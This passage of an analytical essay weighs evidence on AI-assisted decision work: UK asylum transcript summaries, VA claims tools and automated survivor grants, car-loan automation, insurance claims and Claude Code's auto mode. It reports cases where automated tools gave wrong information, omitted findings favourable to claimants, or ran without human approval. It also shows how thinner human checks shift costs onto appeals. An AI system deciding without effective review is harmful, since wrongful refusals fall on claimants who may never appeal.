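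The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) is one of the few government evaluations with comparison groups. Between May and December 2024, British asylum officials tried one tool that summarised interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages, and another that searched official information about applicants' home countries.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
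|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Quality of decisions in a sample | Similar | Similar |

The 32% reduction applies only to the time spent reviewing the transcript, which apparently fell from about 72 minutes to 49, and not to the whole asylum decision. Staff recorded their own times, and the Home Office, which stands to benefit from the tools, doesn't mention assigning staff to the groups at random.

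The 23-minute saving also excludes the time technical specialists spent checking every summary before officials saw it. The specialists removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way, so the average saving across all summaries, including those removed, was about 21 minutes. If each check took ten minutes, the net saving was about 11 minutes, and a 21-minute check would have eliminated it.

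The Home Office's finding on quality covers only summaries that had passed the specialists' check. If the Home Office dropped that check, officials would have to catch the faulty summaries themselves, and the summaries gave no references to the transcript. Some officials said that the lack of references limited the time they saved. Interviewees also said that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence, because the analysts in the farming trial seldom noticed their agent's influence.

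Highlights and citations might preserve more of the human check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) cites an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students analysed legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In the paper's own randomised trial, people worked faster and more accurately when they used a tool with highlights and citations on debt cases in which a court may rule against someone by default.

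The Home Office did not estimate value for money, because it needed a larger sample and the full cost of deployment to do so. In *Asylum*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question about early use of both tools, Norris (2026) repeats that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim.

### Veterans' claims in the United States

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reports a much larger improvement. Its average time to process a claim fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 by April 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). The improvement is credited partly to Automated Decision Support, a tool that searches a veteran's records and compiles a summary sheet for the employee who decides the claim.

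These are calendar days rather than hours of work, and most of them pass before anyone decides the claim. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that 80% of the 600,000 pending claims were at the evidence-gathering stage in July 2026. A tool that collects evidence faster could therefore shorten the wait considerably, even if people check claims as thoroughly as before.

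But the VA has no comparison group, and other changes also affected the wait. The War Horse, a news site about the military, reports that the VA added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and in 2025 raised mandatory overtime from 20 hours a month to 25, which adds about 15% to an ordinary month's work. Representative Nikki Budzinski, however, said that the VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, which should have lengthened the wait.

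GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* quotes an official who credits automated tools with helping the VA complete a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal year 2025. Here too, nobody can calculate the saving per claim without knowing how many hours staff worked.

The VA measures accuracy by rechecking three to five randomly selected claims from each employee every month. In spring 2026, staff had decided about 94% of individual medical issues and processed 84% of whole claims correctly. Accuracy on individual issues was up from 90% at the end of the previous administration, but below the 98% target and the roughly 97% of early 2022. By the VA's own count, then, accuracy didn't collapse as processing got faster. It may have recovered partly because thousands of new employees had gained experience.

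Staff describe a less helpful tool. Jason Anderson, who decided claims until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool was "really hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to find what it had missed. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports employees' complaints that its mistakes can cause benefits to be delayed or denied. Budzinski told a hearing that the VA's tools "often produce incorrect information" and that some examiners feel like unpaid software testers. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports that the VA let go an employee whose data showed that an AI tool was hurting claims. These accounts explain how a tool can create work, but they don't measure how often this happens.

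They also make the saving hard to classify. The VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), pointed out in *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) that the summary sheet does not relieve staff of their duty to search for relevant evidence. An employee who still searches the file saves less time than the sheet seems to offer, while one who relies on the sheet to meet a production target saves more, partly by checking less.

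There is some evidence that these employees' corrections are worth keeping. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined five ways staff override the VA's claims system. The OIG estimated that about 5,200, or 10%, of about 50,800 overrides over six months in 2024 were not warranted. Staff did not properly justify roughly another 4,700. Most overrides were therefore sound, although the estimate doesn't include errors that staff should have overridden and didn't.

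#### Benefits granted without a reviewer

The VA no longer requires a person to review some payments to the families of veterans who died because of their service. Software reads the application and death certificate, applies fixed rules, grants the claim and sends the letter. It passes any claim it can't grant to staff. On ordinary disability claims, a senior employee still authorises the award after confirming that the information is accurate, as VA OIG (2025) explains.

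The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 automatic grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The evidence supported most of them, but at least 2% led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. In one case described by Task & Purpose, a military news site, the software wrongly approved $22,692 within two days.

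The improper payments average about $333 for each of the 8,100 decisions. A reviewer who prevented 60% of them would save $200 per claim, enough to pay for more than three hours of work at an assumed $60 an hour. Removing the reviewer may therefore have cost more than it saved. This comparison is incomplete because the OIG didn't estimate improper payments among similar claims decided by people. The VA's own quality checks can't provide the missing comparison, because the VA uses a less rigorous checklist for automated claims than for staff.

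### Car loans with and without an underwriter

There is better evidence from lending on the effects of removing the person. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021), for example, describes an experiment at a major US car lender that introduced an automated system in 2013. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to either the system or human underwriters, which resulted in about 140,000 loans.

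| | Human underwriters | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on loans | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Borrowers who defaulted | about 23.5% | about 21.9% |
| Interest rate | – | 0.44 percentage points higher |

The automated loans were more profitable and fewer borrowers defaulted, partly because the underwriters had an incentive to win business. The lender imposed stricter terms on loans above 125% of the car's value, and underwriters favoured risky borrowers just below that line, where they could still offer a competitive rate. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the system performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse as loans became riskier and more complex.

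These results don't measure saved wages or time. They are averages per loan, so the lender's total profit depends on how many loans people and the system each made. Some of the lender's gain came from borrowers, because 0.44 points costs them $88 a year on a $20,000 balance. Most importantly for approval work, the experiment compared people with full automation and had no group in which people reviewed the system's proposals.

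A later study suggests that human judgment is more useful when conditions change suddenly. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compared loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. Both lenders automated more decisions for borrowers just above certain credit scores than for similar borrowers just below them. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. After it began, automated loans became an estimated 9.1 percentage points more likely to default within two years. Underwriters had responded to the pandemic by making smaller and shorter loans, while the models still relied on pre-pandemic data. The gap later narrowed, probably as lenders updated their models.

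The 9.1-point estimate is uncertain because being just above a cutoff made automation only about eight percentage points more likely. The method attributes any difference in defaults at the cutoff to the small group of loans automated because of it, so even a minor unrelated difference would badly distort the estimate. But lenders that automated everything also did worse than lenders that kept some underwriters. Those that kept underwriters moved only slightly more work to them during the crisis, partly because they couldn't hire and train more people quickly. A firm that has dismissed its underwriters would find this even harder.

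### Insurance claims and software

The evidence for insurance claims is weaker. Carrier Management (2026) cites a report by Sedgwick, a claims-management company, that AI made processing 80% faster for some insurers' low-severity claims. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* repeats a statement from a World Economic Forum article that Allianz Partners cut processing from days to minutes, with people still overseeing it. Neither account gives a comparison group, and a claim that spends less time in a queue may still take just as much staff time.

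Faster steps also don't guarantee lower costs. Risk & Insurance's *If AI Is So Efficient, Why Aren’t Insurers Seeing the Savings?* (2026) cites research across industries in which only 5% to 15% of firms reported that AI had meaningfully affected profit. An insurer that saves ten minutes per claim lowers its costs only if it then employs fewer people or handles more claims.

*AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (2025) reports that at one insurer, the AI identified five items for investigation that claims handlers had missed, and the handlers identified three that the AI had missed. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the insurer could miss items its handlers would catch if it kept only the software. The handlers and the AI missed different items, unlike the testers and the classifier in Anthropic's experiment.

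Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code's auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted to a project). The agent can work longer in this mode because it rarely has to wait for approval. Anthropic sells the product, and users chose the mode themselves.

This self-selection could explain much of the difference. Suppose the developers who choose auto mode were already submitting 12 changes a week, while the others were submitting 10. If auto mode raises their output to 12.5, they submit 25% more than the others, but only 4% more than they did before. People with large, well-defined tasks also have more reason to let an agent run alone. Anthropic could measure the effect by turning auto mode on for randomly chosen teams and comparing their output with that of the other teams. It would also need to measure the quality and size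 of the changes, and the time colleagues spend reviewing them.

Other estimates for coding vary widely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used an AI model to estimate how long tasks would have taken seven of its technical staff without AI. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) concluded that Claude Code made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity after taking account of how often Claude fails at tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

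The main savings come from different sources:

| | Faster preparation | Less checking | Reviewer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum summaries | Probably most of the 23 minutes | Possible, not measured | No |
| Veterans' disability claims | Probably the tool's main effect | Possible, not measured | No |
| Survivors' benefits | Yes | Does not apply | Yes, for claims the software grants |
| Car loans | Not measured | Does not apply | Yes |
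| Claude Code's auto mode | No | Does not apply | Yes, for most commands |

### How shorter checks can save nothing

A hypothetical benefits office handles 1,000 claims. Working by hand, staff spend 45 minutes preparing each claim and 15 minutes checking and deciding it, and they make 40 errors. Software cuts the preparation to ten minutes but proposes the wrong decision on 100 claims. If staff still spend 15 minutes checking each claim, they catch 60 of these errors and miss 40, which leaves as many errors as before. If they spend only three minutes, they catch 20 and miss 80.

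Of every 40 people who receive a wrong decision, 20 complain and get it corrected, which takes the office two hours each. Another ten go to a formal appeal, which takes 16 hours each, and the last ten give up. That makes 200 hours of rework for every 40 errors. Leaving out wrongful overrides, the office's hours are:

| | By hand | Software, 15-minute check | Software, 3-minute check | Software, no reviewer |
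|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 750 | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| Checking | 250 | 250 | 50 | 0 |
| Rework | 200 | 200 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 1,200 | 617 | 617 | 667 |
| Wrong decisions | 40 | 40 | 80 | 100 |

Faster preparation saves 583 hours and does no harm. Shorter checks save another 200 hours, but the extra complaints and appeals take 200 hours to handle. Removing the reviewer saves 50 more hours of checking but adds 100 hours of rework. A manager who records only the time spent per case would see an improvement at each step, particularly if a different department handles appeals.

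The result depends on how many people object. If only a third as many complained or appealed, the three-minute check would save the office 133 hours after rework, and removing the reviewer would save 17 more. The same number of people would receive wrong decisions, and the office would save time because fewer of them objected.

### What appeals reveal

An office's accounts don't include the losses of the people it makes decisions about. Appealing takes time and sometimes income, and people who never contest a wrongful refusal lose the whole benefit.

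Like the 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit, the 82% success rate among Medicare Advantage appeals doesn't measure how many refusals were wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Patients appeal 30 of the wrong refusals and 10 of the correct ones, and the appeal body decides every case correctly. It reverses 30 of 40 refusals, or 75%, although only 10% of all refusals were wrong. If 400 refusals had been wrong, the same numbers of appeals would still produce a 75% reversal rate. Some reversals also rest on evidence the patient supplied later, so the first reviewer may have made no mistake.

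Random checks provide better evidence of faults than appeals do. A senior VA official told Congress that about 11% of decisions lead to an appeal, while the VA's checks find a fault in 16% of claims. In 1,000 claims, that is 110 appeals and 160 faulty claims. Even if every appeal concerned a faulty claim, 50 faulty claims would go unappealed. If only half did, 105 would. Some of these faults are probably minor or favour the veteran, so some veterans would have had no reason to appeal.

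The same official said that the appeal rate had stayed steady. But Katz (2026), in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, reports that the number of pending higher-level reviews, in which the VA takes a second look at a claim, has doubled since January 2025. Faster decisions lead to more requests for review even at a constant rate, and slow handling of those requests also increases the number pending.

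Correcting a wrong decision can take much longer than the time an office saved by making it quickly. British asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in spring 2025, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. John Cordle, a navy veteran, filed a disability claim in 2022 and was refused three times before an appeal board approved it in late 2025. The approval was worth another $1,400 a month. His story doesn't connect the refusals to automation, but it gives an idea of what a mistaken refusal can cost.

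Poor explanations make appeals harder. Katz describes a veteran whose refusal letter relied on a medical opinion his doctor had never given and mentioned conditions he didn't have. The VA's automated letters to survivors often left out findings in the family's favour. Such findings normally bind officials who handle later claims, so leaving one out could harm even a family that received the benefit. In Britain, the Home Office does not tell asylum applicants when it uses the AI tools, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*. Applicants can't easily challenge a faulty summary they don't know exists.

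### What decision subjects gain

Faster decisions also benefit the people waiting for them. A veteran owed $1,400 a month who gets a decision after 81 days instead of 141 receives about $2,800 sooner. For someone behind on rent, two months can matter more than a small change in the chance of an error. Even an early refusal helps, because the person can appeal or look for other help sooner.

Consistent decisions are fairer when the rule is sound. Automated loan decisions don't depend on how badly an underwriter wants to win the business that day. Fewer defaults are good for borrowers too, although these borrowers paid higher interest. But a bad rule affects everyone it covers. In at least 8,000 of the VA's 8,100 automated survivor decisions, the decision or its letter had a legal or procedural fault, mostly because the software repeated the same omissions. Somebody has to notice such a fault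 first, but the VA can then fix it once for all future claims, which is easier than retraining thousands of people.

Most of these gains don't require less checking. Suppose faster preparation brings each of the benefits office's 1,000 decisions forward by 60 days, saving 60,000 days of waiting. Shorter checks might save another day per decision, or 1,000 days in total. But if the 40 additional people who receive a wrong decision each wait 50 weeks for a correction, they lose 14,000 days in total, and those who give up lose more. Shorter checks would help claimants more if many cases were waiting for review, but most of the VA's pending claims are still waiting for evidence.
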